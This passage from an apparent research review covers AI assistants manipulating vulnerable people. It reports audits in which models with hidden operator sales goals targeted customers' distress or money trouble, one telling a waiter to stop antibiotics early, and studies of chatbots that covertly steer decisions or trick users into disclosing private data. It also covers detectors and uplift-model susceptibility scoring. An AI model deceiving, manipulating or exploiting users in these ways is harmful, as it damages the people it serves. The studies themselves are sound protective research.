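| Open-source, covert | 0.4 | 10.2 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Open-source, incentive | 11.6 | 15.8 | −8.4 | −0.4 |
| Closed-source, overt | 8.7 | 9.0 | −6.8 | −0.6 |
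| Closed-source, covert | 7.0 | 14.9 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Closed-source, incentive | 11.9 | 10.8 | −8.2 | −0.4 |

When open-source models pursued the goal openly, the results for distress and financial strain were fairly precise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 5.2 to 8.2 points and 8.3 to 12.4 points, respectively. Telling those models to hide the goal cut their pushing to 26.2 percent and removed the targeting of distress, but hardly changed the targeting of financial strain.

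Customers who said they knew little were exploited less than those who claimed some knowledge. Perhaps it is easier to tell a knowledgeable customer that she doesn't need a second opinion. Despite the zero for people with nobody to ask, models did not leave them alone. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, sold one such customer a technical support plan by comparing it to having a friendly expert available.

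Closed-source models vary widely around their averages. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies under any instruction, compared with 1.4 percent when it had no goal. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the goal in 31.3 percent of overt replies, but its $\tau$ for financial strain was −6.7, meaning it used a comfortable budget as a selling point more than a tight one. It advised one customer who was short of money *not* to buy the $120 seat selection it was supposed to sell. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the audit, had a $\tau$ of 19.4 for distress and 21.6 for financial strain. So models can avoid targeting, but newer ones don't always do so.

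### Exploitation or good advice?

Subtracting the rate when the model has no goal removes much of the effect of ordinary adaptation. If people short of money are better off with the other option, the model should also tell them so when it has no goal.

Some goals involve skipping a protection, such as having a mechanic inspect a used car. Skipping the inspection does save money, so a customer's tight budget is a true and relevant reason to skip it, but the labels count mentioning the budget as exploitation. Under the overt instruction, $\tau$ for financial strain in open-source models was 12.7 points when the goal was to skip a protection and 5.7 points when it was the costlier or faster option. The 5.7 points are better evidence of exploitation, because a lack of money is rarely a reason to spend more. Distress showed the opposite pattern, with 14.5 points for costlier or faster options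 and only 1.7 for skipped protections.

Assistants can give true reasons for bad advice. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite told a waiter who was short of money to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on the fourth day and described the remaining pills as "mostly just an expensive precaution".

The audit shows models targeting a customer's weakness in response to an operator's instruction. The overt instruction gave only a goal and never mentioned the weakness, so the model found a way to use it without being told to. We can't tell from the audit where the models learned to do this. Training on user feedback might have contributed, and so might the sales copy in their training text.

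Assistants can also steer people without a goal from an operator. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) gave 13 personal agents access to a user's emails and profile and asked them to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of them systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users, even though the requests were identical. Some agents kept doing this after the user had told them to find the cheapest option, so they were not adapting to what the user wanted. Without that instruction, the pattern could be ordinary adaptation, since a rich traveller may well prefer to pay for a better flight. The experiments tested finished agents and did not vary their training, so they are not evidence that the agents learned this behaviour from feedback.

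The agents could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task. Blocking financial details largely removed the difference, but blocking other personal details did not, and for insurance it increased the difference by up to 40 percent. Mireshghallah found that more capable models were no better, and the effect was largest in Claude Opus 4.8.

### Detection from the conversation alone

A consumer-protection body reading complaint transcripts would see the customer's and the assistant's messages, but not the operator's instruction. To find out how much such a body could detect, Jiang and colleagues trained small language models as detectors on overt replies from the open-source models. They tested the detectors on new scenarios, other instructions and the closed-source models.

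The main task was to tell exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk, where guessing would be right half the time. The best detector was right 79 percent of the time when given only the reply, and 83 percent when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models with no special training averaged at most 62 percent.

Detection was worst for the customers who most needed it. With open-source models, the best detector missed 28.6 percent of exploitative pushes to customers who were short of money, but only 10.4 percent of those to customers with no money problems. This may be because comforting and exploitative sentences both mention the customer's troubles, often in the same words.

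The detectors also performed worse on weaknesses absent from their training data, and real customers will disclose many of those. A detector trained on all four weaknesses ranked a random exploitative push above a random ordinary one 84 percent of the time. When the researchers left one weakness out of training and tested on it, the figure fell to 73 percent.

False alarms are another problem, because exploitation may be rare in practice. In a more realistic mixture, where 9.1 percent of replies were exploitative pushes, one detector found 67 percent of those pushes, but about a third of the replies it flagged were not exploitative. If only 1 percent of replies were exploitative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 84 percent of the flagged replies would be false alarms.

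Correctly flagging a reply does not show that the operator is responsible for it. A separate detector estimated whether a push came from an operator's goal or from the model's own tendencies. It did well with overt goals, but for closed-source models with covert goals its ranking was right only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding covert examples to the training data raised that figure to 84 percent. The two human annotators were 56 and 66 percent accurate on a sample of covert replies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

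A single transcript can't establish targeting, because targeting is a difference in how an assistant treats two people. An auditor with access to the live assistant could send it matched messages, as the researchers did. But without the no-goal replies for comparison, the auditor could mistake ordinary adaptation for targeting.

### What hidden goals do to people

The customers in the audit were fictional, so it shows what models write but not whether their messages influence real people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers with hidden objectives on 233 people. Each participant discussed three hypothetical decisions with an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some chose products such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle problems such as a fight with a close friend.

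One adviser was neutral. Another followed a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points if the participant chose a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one. In the emotional scenarios, participants moved to a harmful option in 12.8 percent of cases with the neutral adviser and 42.3 percent with the adviser following the hidden rule. A third adviser had the same rule and a list of established manipulation tactics, but the list made almost no difference (41.5 percent).

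Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the version published in a journal in September 2026, in which the hidden objective multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* overstates this result by reporting that people chose bad options five to eight times more often. A rise from 12.8 to 42.3 percent, for example, multiplies the odds by 5 but the percentage by only 3.3.

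These advisers were following an instruction, as an operator's assistant would, and didn't choose whom to manipulate. All of them, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality profile, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring the advice to that profile did any extra harm.

The effect was also too broad to come from a tiny minority, as in other experiments. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 3,700 people chose between two index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell from 64 to 34 percent. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest made no difference, much like the warning banners described earlier. The bounds on harm given earlier imply that the chatbot led between 30 and 64 percent of people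 to the wrong choice.

Experts can be just as easy to influence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. At each step, the agent favoured one of two defensible methods, picked at random, and the specialists chose the favoured method 86 percent of the time. The agent argued honestly, so it influenced the specialists without manipulating them, but only 15 percent of them mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

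An operator whose chatbot can sway a third of its customers has little need to find the most susceptible 2 percent. Targeting them becomes more attractive when most customers would resist, or when manipulating everyone would bring complaints.

### Manipulating more often without succeeding more often

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, gives reasons to doubt that a company could judge the danger of a model by counting its manipulative replies. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Some participants read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt,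 and in the other they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

The table gives the share who switched to the promoted side, among people who had started out on the other.

| Subject | Slanted cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

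In the public policy experiments, the instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but the model did not change significantly more minds there or in finance. In health, the instructions made a clear difference. The researchers counted techniques only in the public policy conversations, so we don't know whether the model used more of them in the health conversations or used them more effectively.

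Participants' views changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

### Looking for a susceptible group

The DeepMind experiments compare subgroups only by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, each country's figures combine people who talked to the AI with people who only read cards, so they show how readily participants changed their views or committed money, not how susceptible they were to the AI. The researchers also asked participants about their trust in AI and their skill in using it, and could use those answers to look for a more susceptible group. They leave studying the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work.

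Sabour and colleagues looked for individual differences and found that, in the financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful changes (p = 0.03). The evidence was weaker that unemployed people (p = 0.08) and people who trusted AI more (p = 0.09) also did so. The analysis included many characteristics, so a few results like these could easily arise by chance.

A bigger problem is that the statistical model estimates a single effect for each characteristic across all three advisers. It would find the same link if people with low self-esteem made worse choices with any adviser, including the neutral one. To show that they are more susceptible to manipulation, the analysis would have to find a larger gap between the neutral and manipulative advisers for them. The data could support this test, but with about 39 people in each group it would detect only a large difference.

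Sabour and colleagues also excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, to avoid causing them distress. That was the right decision, but it removed many of the people who might be most at risk. An audit with fictional customers can include characters in a crisis without endangering anybody, but it can't measure how real people in a crisis would respond.

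## How is one person's susceptibility estimated, and who does it already?

An experiment can't reveal a message's effect on one particular person, because nobody can both see the message and go without it at the same moment. If $Y_i(1)$ is person $i$'s outcome with the message and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome without it, the effect on that person is $D_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and one of the two terms is always missing.

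*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) estimates the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people who share the same recorded characteristics. Companies also estimate this effect.

### The two-model method

The simplest way to estimate it takes four steps:

1. Show the message to a random group of people and withhold it from another random group.
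2. Fit a model to the exposed group that predicts the outcome from a person's record.
3. Fit a separate model to the held-out group.
4. Put one person's record, $x$, into both models and subtract.

The estimate is

$$\hat d(x) = \hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x),$$

where $\hat\mu_1$ is the model fitted to exposed people and $\hat\mu_0$ is the model fitted to held-out people. Here is an invented example, in which the message is an advertisement and the outcome is buying the product within a week.

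| Person | Predicted chance of buying with the ad | Without the ad | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Ben | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

An advertiser using the two-model method would send the ad to Ana, while one using a model that predicts only who will buy would send it to Ben, who would buy without it.

The random assignment in step 1 is essential. If the platform had chosen who saw the ad, the exposed group would probably contain more people like Ben, and the ad would seem to work better than it did. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) notes that, in large field experiments, model-based estimates of advertising effects have differed substantially from randomised ones.

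The method also needs a lot of data. Even with 1,000 people like Ana in each group, her estimated effect of 2 points would have a standard error of about 1 point. People rarely share exactly the same detailed record, so in practice the two models have to generalise from people with similar records, and they may do so differently. Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has the same effect on everyone. Only ten people receive it, so a sensible modeller fits a straight line to their outcomes. The untreated group is large enough to support a more detailed curve with two jumps. Subtracting the curve from the line gives an estimated effect that also jumps, so the treatment wrongly appears to affect some people more than others.

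Their alternative is to subtract the untreated model's prediction from each treated person's actual outcome and model those differences directly. It did well in their simulations, although no method was best in all of them. They also applied it to two real persuasion experiments, one on a mailing that encouraged people to vote and one on doorstep conversations about prejudice. In both, the effect varied with people's recorded characteristics.

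### People with identical records

Ana's 2 points are the ad's average effect on everyone with her record. The ad might make each of 100 such people slightly more likely to buy, or it might turn two people who would never have bought into certain buyers and not affect the other 98. The method gives all 100 the same score either way.

Künzel and colleagues split the expected error of such a score into two parts:

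$$\mathbb{E}\big[(D_i - \hat d)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(D_i - d(x))^2 \mid x\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(d(x) - \hat d)^2\big].$$

Here $d(x)$ is the true average effect for people with record $x$. Better modelling can shrink only the last term, because the term before it is the real variation among people with the same record, which no method that uses only the record can reduce. If two in 100 people with the same record are certain to be converted and the rest are unaffected, that variation is $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$. Scoring everyone zero would give an error of 0.0200, so a perfect estimate of the average would reduce the error by 2 percent.

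The two-model method can find a susceptible 2 percent only if something in their records sets them apart. A record of how each person responded to earlier messages would probably help most.

### Snap's influenceability scores

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, has used the two-model method to score its users on what it calls "user influenceability". *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (Shi, Grotts and colleagues, 2025) defines this as how much seeing ads on Snapchat raises the chance that a user will "convert", meaning take an action the advertiser wants, such as making a purchase. The paper appeared online in late 2025 but carries a 2022 copyright line, so the system may date from around 2022, and Snap may have changed it since.

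The training data came from Snap's randomised advertising experiments, hundreds of which ran every day. The experiments covered hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars of advertising, with around 1,000 features for each observation. One general model and ten models for particular industries produced new scores for hundreds of millions of users each week, which Snap fed into its ad-targeting tools. In an early test, this improved the company's key business metrics by about six times the amount Snap usually considers significant, though the paper doesn't name them.

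This is the closest published example of a company estimating susceptibility for individual users on a large scale and acting on the estimates. But the score measures purchases and similar actions, which can change without any lasting change in preferences. Someone may buy running shoes because an ad told her about a pair she would have wanted anyway.

A high score may not even mean that each ad easily influences the user. Snap compares users by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they saw the ad. Someone who opens Snapchat twenty times a day sees more ads than someone who opens it once a week, and could get a higher score for that reason alone. To estimate susceptibility in the sense of $\gamma$, Snap would have to account for the number of exposures and measure both groups' preferences some weeks later.

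The choice of experiments could also make a small group of susceptible users harder to find. The models did best when Shi and colleagues trained them only on recent experiments with large average effects. A campaign that strongly influenced 2 percent of users and nobody else might have had too small an average effect to be included.

Snap built a second set of scores, for "user sensitivity", from experiments that withheld particular kinds of ads. Eighteen models estimated how much those ads reduced each user's engagement with the app. The company suggests using these scores when choosing which ad to show someone. Its reasons are commercial, since users who stay engaged see more ads in the long run, but the example shows that a platform can also use such estimates to spare the people who react worst.

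### What Snap's accuracy measure leaves unchecked

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true individual effects to compare the scores with, so they rely on the area under the uplift curve (AUUC). The curve is based on an experiment that the model has not seen, with participants sorted from highest score to lowest. At each point down the list, it shows how many extra conversions the ad caused among the people so far, estimated by comparing exposed and held-out users. If the scores are good, most of the extra conversions come from people near the top.

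*Denoised IPW-Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation in Randomized Experiments* (2025) has an example from public advertising data. Showing the ad only to the half of people with the highest scores would have produced about 91 percent of the extra website visits, compared with about 50 percent for a randomly chosen half.

With its best selection of training experiments, Snap got an average AUUC of 0.56 over 160 test experiments (95 percent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.62). In a common version of AUUC, where the curve ends at 1, random sorting averages 0.5. If Snap used that version, its scores sorted users only a little better than chance. That would be consistent with the results of its sensitivity models, which beat random sorting by 20 percent on average. Even a small advantage can be worth a lot of money across hundreds of millions of users.

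AUUC tests the order of the scores, and only for groups. It does not check whether a predicted effect of 2 points is really 2 points, or whether the prediction for any particular person is right. It also can't reveal a susceptible minority, because very different populations can get nearly the same score. Perfect sorting would score 0.74 on the common scale in the population from earlier, where 2 percent of users have a susceptibility of 0.50 and the rest 0.01. It would score 0.75 if half of the users responded equally and the other half not at all.

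### Related systems at Spotify and iFood

Other companies have more recent systems with the same components. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Spotify designed to stop recommending things to users who would have played them anyway. Spotify already withheld recommendations in a small random share of cases. The researchers used the resulting data to train a network with two outputs, one predicting whether a user will stream something if it is recommended and the other predicting whether they will if it is not.

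They could not simply subtract one prediction from the other, because Spotify measured the two outcomes over different periods. It counted streams within minutes or hours for users who got a recommendation, but within two days for users who did not. Suppose that 10 percent of users stream an album within hours of a recommendation and 15 percent do so within two days, while 12 percent of users who get no recommendation stream it within two days. The recommendation adds 3 percentage points over two days, but subtracting the recorded figures gives −2. An estimate of preference change would be wrong in the same way if the exposed group answered a survey immediately and the held-out group answered it a month later.

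Instead, Spotify made a recommendation only when the first prediction was high and the second was low. In a test on millions of users, this cut recommendations by 7 percent without a statistically significant fall in listening to the recommended content.

*LCM-Promo* (2026) describes a system at iFood, a food-delivery company, that predicts how lapsed customers in Brazil will respond to discounts. In a one-month test it raised orders by 1 percent and cut the cost of promotions by 6 percent, and iFood then extended it to all lapsed customers. The system clusters customers by traits such as city and stage of the customer relationship, and estimates an average response for each cluster. If 2 percent of the people in every cluster found discounts irresistible, no one could identify them from these averages.

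### Randomising the same person many times

Medical researchers can learn about someone whose record looks ordinary by running an "N-of-1" trial, in which one patient alternates between a treatment and a comparison in random order. The researcher then compares the patient's periods on each. Health apps use a faster version called a micro-randomised trial. *Personalizing digital mental health*, for example, reports a trial in which the text message each participant got, if any, was chosen at random every day for 60 days, and participants were asked to rate their mood three hours later.

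This method can detect a susceptible person who has no distinguishing features, which the two-model method can't, but it needs many observations per person. In the earlier example, about 100 measured shifts per person were enough to identify 95% of the susceptible users. That calculation assumed that each observation measured a shift directly. A within-person trial has to subtract the average on unexposed occasions from the average on exposed ones. If the two kinds of occasion are equally common, this quadruples the variance of the estimate, so the same accuracy takes about 400 occasions.

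HeartSteps, a series of trials of an app that encourages walking, comes close to that number. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial in which 91 people with mildly high blood pressure used the app for 90 days. The app decided five times a day whether to send a suggestion, which gave up to 450 decisions per person. The trial measured how many steps the person took in the half hour after each decision. Each user had a separate copy of the learning algorithm, which kept a forecast of whether a suggestion would help and used it to set the odds of sending one.

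For 18 of the 63 users with enough usable data, the forecast favoured the same choice at least 90 percent of the time, and for 17 of them that choice was to send a suggestion. To test whether this was luck, Ghosh and colleagues reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of the users, for whom suggestions made no difference. About a fifth of the simulated trials had more than 18 users with such consistent forecasts, but none had 17 or more whose forecasts consistently favoured sending. For 13 of the 18 users, the forecasts were also unlikely to arise by chance in simulations of that user.

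This is good evidence that the suggestions worked for some people, but weaker evidence that people differed in how they responded, because the simulations assumed no effect on anyone. Suggestions that helped all users equally would also have produced many consistently favourable forecasts. Repeating the simulations with the same positive effect for everybody would better test whether some users were unusually responsive.

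A trial of this size is also too small to study a rare group. If 2 percent of people are susceptible, a trial with 91 participants would include about two of them on average, and would have a 16 percent chance of including none. The other HeartSteps trials each had fewer than about 150 participants, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026), so they are also too small. A large platform would have enough people and enough occasions to test them, but its experiments would themselves influence the users.

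### Effects that do not wear off

Within-person trials work best when an effect appears quickly and then disappears. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023) explains that ordinary statistical tools are enough then, but that sound conclusions are much harder to draw when effects persist. Random ordering does not remove this problem, although *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (2024) finds that some researchers have written as if it did.

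Comparing a person's days with and without an item can miss a lasting change in preferences, because the change carries over to the days without it. Suppose a woman with a susceptibility of 0.50 has tastes that start one unit away from an item, and she sees it on days 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a ten-day period. Under the mere-exposure rule, she has moved 0.50 of the way toward it by the end of day 1 and stays there on day 2, then reaches 0.75 by the end of day 3 and stays there on day 4. After ten days she has moved 97 percent of the way. Yet her average position is 0.81 both on the days with the item and on the days without it, so a simple comparison shows no effect.

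Comparing daily *changes* in her tastes would reveal the effect, since they shift only on days when she sees the item. But the changes shrink as her tastes approach the item, and average only 0.19 over the five exposures. To recover her true susceptibility of 0.50, the researcher needs to know how far her tastes were from the item before each exposure and assume the right rule for how they change.

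Waiting between exposures may not help, because the recommender can also prolong an effect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that temporarily promoted celebrity videos urging people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by almost 15 percent during the campaign and stayed higher for weeks afterwards as the recommender learned from what people had watched.

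### Partial pooling in a health app

Few people provide hundreds of clean observations, so health apps often combine each user's data with everyone else's. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, give each user a set of response weights equal to the population's weights plus a personal deviation:

$$w_i = w_{\text{pop}} + u_i.$$

They assume that the deviations follow a bell curve and estimate its width from the data as the trial goes on. The more users' responses differ, the wider the curve, and the more the algorithm relies on each user's own data instead of treating users alike.

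Tomkins and colleagues tested this on groups of 32 simulated users, based on an early HeartSteps trial. In one test, half of the users did best with a walking suggestion in 75 percent of situations, and the other half in 25 percent. The algorithms' input did not include which half each user was in. The table gives the share of occasions on which each half got the suggestion.

| Method | Users who should get it often | Users who should get it rarely | Gap |
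|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 49% | 46% | 3 points |
| A separate model for each user | 65% | 49% | 16 points |
| Partial pooling | 59% | 36% | 23 points |

Partial pooling distinguished the halves best, though the ideal gap was 50 points. The result is little evidence of how well it would detect a susceptible 2 percent, since 32 users would include less than one such person on average. The bell curve would stay narrow with so rare a group, and shrinkage would hide unusual users for a long time, as in the earlier calculation.

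Personal estimates are also of little use if people hardly differ. *A Series of Personalized Melatonin Supplement Interventions for Poor Sleep* found so little variation in how participants responded that it estimated future single-person trials would have only 7 to 23 percent statistical power.

### Hidden states at Netflix

The hidden classes in the Netflix study by Lan and colleagues are states that people move in and out of. The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a user is in one of a few states each day, switches between them with certain probabilities, and behaves differently in each. They fitted it to 180 days of records of when and how long people watched, and whether they were starting, continuing or rewatching something. They used a tenth of the experiment's roughly 24 million users to fit the states, and the rest to estimate the effect of new recommendation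 models in each state.

Lan and colleagues describe their five states as "temporary behavioral contexts, not permanent member types", so the approach is promising for susceptibility that comes and goes, for example with grief or mania. The approach needs months of history for each user but only one randomised comparison, so no user has to go through hundreds of trials.

Effects are harder to estimate for rare states. Lan and colleagues simulated 50,000 users whose histories pointed to the right state 80 percent of the time. With three equally common states, the typical error in an estimated effect was 0.021. For a state with 10 percent of users, the error was 0.054, compared with a true effect of 1. They tested nothing rarer, but the same set-up with a 2 percent state gives an error of about 0.2. With 10 million users, that error would be less than 0.02, so a company like Netflix has enough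 data to study a state this rare.

The model would first have to include such a state. Lan and colleagues stopped at five states because a sixth improved the average fit very little. A state that covers 2 percent of users might also improve it too little to be included, even if it mattered a great deal to the people in it. The states also come from viewing habits, which may be unrelated to how easily someone is influenced.

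Even a precise estimate for a rare state does not identify the people in it. If histories are right 80 percent of the time and the state covers 2 percent of users, only about 14 in 100 of the people whose histories point to it are in it. Histories could still be a useful first step. Suppose the people in this state are the ones with a susceptibility of 0.50. If a within-person trial found an average effect of 0.50, it would need about 130 occasions to make it more likely than not that someone picked at random was in the state, but only about 60 for someone whose history already pointed to it.

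## What does modelling each person's susceptibility cost in privacy?

Estimating someone's susceptibility usually takes a long record of what they saw and how they responded. Such a record is a privacy risk because it can leak, and a record of conversations with a chatbot may be very intimate. A company may also infer from it an addiction, an illness or loneliness that the person never mentioned. Anyone who obtains the resulting susceptibility score can use it to exploit the person as well as to protect them.

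A company can reduce one of these costs without reducing the others. Deleting the record but keeping the score, for example, addresses only the first. And a system can sometimes infer a lot from one short conversation.

### What a system can infer or draw out

Companies have other reasons to keep detailed records of their users. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for models that adapt to each person's past conversations, ratings, edits and corrections, and to signs of urgency or stress. On one benchmark, such models did 15 to 30 percent better than models without personalisation. A company that already personalises its chatbot this way would need few new records to estimate susceptibility, so most of the added loss of privacy would come from the inference and the resulting score.

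Language models were already good at inferring personal facts in 2023, when Robin Staab and colleagues published *Beyond Memorization*. They gave models real Reddit users' comments and asked them to guess facts such as each person's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. Susceptibility is harder to guess and check than a home town. But Mireshghallah's agents inferred wealth from unrelated emails, so hiding the obviously sensitive messages may not be enough to prevent such inferences.

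A chatbot can also get people to reveal more. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, built chatbots that did an ordinary task for the user while secretly trying to obtain private information. As the conversation went on, a language model estimated how willing the user was to disclose things, and how precise their disclosures were. The chatbot then chose one of four strategies:

| User | Strategy |
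|---|---|
| Willing and precise | Drift from a comfortable topic to a sensitive one |
| Unwilling but precise | Say something false about the user and wait for a correction |
| Willing but imprecise | Mention what other people do, then ask |
| Unwilling and imprecise | Mislead the user about why the information would help |

A chatbot recommending restaurants might wrongly assume that the user has a large budget, then learn the real budget when the user objects.

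In a test with 84 people, the adaptive chatbot obtained the specific information it targeted 73.3 percent of the time. Using strategies roughly tripled disclosure of this information compared with an equally discreet chatbot that had none. Participants did not notice the manipulation, and they rated the manipulative chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy. The test shows that a system can build a crude but useful model of a user within a single conversation. However, the sample was small and the chatbots were instructed to pry, so ordinary assistants may not behave this way.

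### One ranking, two uses

A company that ranks its users by susceptibility could use the ranking either to stop pressuring the most susceptible people or to target them. Snap's two sets of scores, one for finding people whom ads influence and one suited to sparing people whom ads annoy, show that a single company can have both motives. Even if a company builds a score to protect people, it could be used to exploit them after a bad quarter, a change of owner or a data breach.

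However, the two uses need different levels of accuracy. In the first feedback example, exploiting a user paid only above a 43 percent chance that the user was gameable. The threshold for protection can be much lower. If a protective measure is worth $B$ to a susceptible user and costs anyone else $C$, it is worthwhile when the probability that the user is susceptible exceeds

$$\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

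With $B = 30$ and $C = 1$, that is 3.2 percent. A score could therefore be accurate enough to help people but too imprecise to make exploiting them worthwhile. Differential privacy can make a score less precise by a known amount.

### A flag that is wrong on purpose

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about one person's data. In the local version, each person's device adds randomness before anything reaches the company. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies local differential privacy at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two people's records $x$ and $x'$ and any output $s$,

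$$P[M(x) = s] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') = s].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. When $\varepsilon = 1$, no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely for one person as for another.

If the output is now a flag that marks someone as susceptible, and 2 percent of people are again susceptible, the odds that a given person is susceptible are 2 to 98 before anyone sees the flag. The flag can multiply those odds by at most 2.72, to 5.4 to 98. So at most about 5 percent of flagged people are susceptible, however good the record and the model are.

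A method called randomised response reaches this limit. The device works out the correct answer, reports it with a probability of 73 percent, and otherwise reports the opposite. Among 100,000 users, the method would flag about 1,460 of the 2,000 susceptible people and about 26,400 people who are not susceptible.

The table gives the largest possible share of flagged people who are susceptible.

| $\varepsilon$ | Odds multiplied by at most | If 2% are susceptible | If 0.2% are susceptible |
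|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 55 | 53% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 403 | 89% | 45% |

The smaller the group of unusually susceptible people, the more the flag has to reveal about each person to be useful for finding that group.

A 5 percent flag still justifies the protective measure above for the people it picks out, though not for everyone, since 2 percent is below the threshold of 3.2 percent. It is also far too weak to make exploitation worthwhile in the feedback example, which would need an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.6. The result about exploitation depends on what the exploiter has to lose. A spammer who doesn't care about annoying ordinary users could profit from a very weak flag.

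The company can also estimate how many users are susceptible without knowing who they are, because it knows how often the devices give the wrong answer and can correct the total. The estimate of 2 percent would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points with 100,000 users and about 0.03 with 10 million.

The guarantee limits only the information that the flag adds. A chatbot company that can read the conversations may be able to identify susceptible people without a flag. Sending more flags also reveals more about the person. If a device sends four separately randomised flags at $\varepsilon = 1$ and all four are positive, the chance that the person is susceptible can reach 53 percent, the same as with one positive flag at $\varepsilon = 4$.

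### Learning from people who are almost unique

Differential privacy can also apply to training. The company then holds everyone's records and adds noise while training the model, so that the finished model would be almost the same without any one person's data. The 5 percent limit doesn't apply to such a model. The guarantee protects the people whose records trained it, and the model can still give an accurate answer about someone when given that person's own record.

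On a large platform, a private model can learn what susceptible people have in common if they resemble one another, since two percent of 800 million users is 16 million people. But there may be thousands of ways to be susceptible, each shared by only a few people.

Vitaly Feldman studied this sort of problem in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Suppose 10,000 unusual patterns of behaviour are each shared by one user in a million, so that together they cover 1 percent of users. A training set of a million users would contain about 37 percent of the patterns exactly once and 26 percent more than once, and would miss the rest. A model that memorised every example could recognise 63 percent of new users with such patterns, while one that ignored patterns that appeared only once could recognise 26 percent.

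Feldman proved that when rare types together make up enough of the population, a learner has to memorise some individual examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. Differential privacy rules this out, because removing a memorised record would noticeably change the model. In the example, overall accuracy falls by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the loss would again barely show in an average.

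The usual method of private training can also make a model less accurate for groups that are uncommon but not unique. It caps the effect of each example on the model and then adds noise. When a model still does badly on a rare group, that group's examples would normally produce large corrections, and the cap shrinks large corrections most. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that private training reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others. For example, a gender classifier lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces.

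Later work shows that private training need not reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Leonard Berrada and colleagues started with models already trained on large datasets without privacy protection, and used private training only for the final stage. Their classifiers of medical images were nearly as accurate as ordinary models, with no larger gaps between demographic groups. But the researchers could measure those gaps only because they knew which group each patient belonged to. Nobody could run that check for a hidden susceptible minority without first identifying some of its members.

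### Keeping the estimate out of the company's hands

A phone could calculate a susceptibility score for its owner and never send it anywhere. This would make it hard for the company to sell the score or lose it to hackers. It would do less to prevent exploitation, because an app on the phone could use the score to choose what to show without anyone at the company seeing it. It would also do little for privacy when the chatbot runs on the company's servers, because those servers receive every message.

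Alternatively, a system could show the estimate only to the user, who could then set limits in advance. In the experiments described earlier, warning banners did not reliably reduce a chatbot's influence, but feedback on its errors did. Neither included information about people's own susceptibility. A user who can see the estimate can also be pressured to show it to a partner or an employer.

Deleting the estimate after each session would suit a temporary state, such as an episode of mania. But identifying most of the susceptible users took about 100 observations in the earlier example, and a single session may provide only five. If the company has already trained a system on the estimates, deleting them also doesn't remove what the system learned.

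### Guessing who is a child or in crisis

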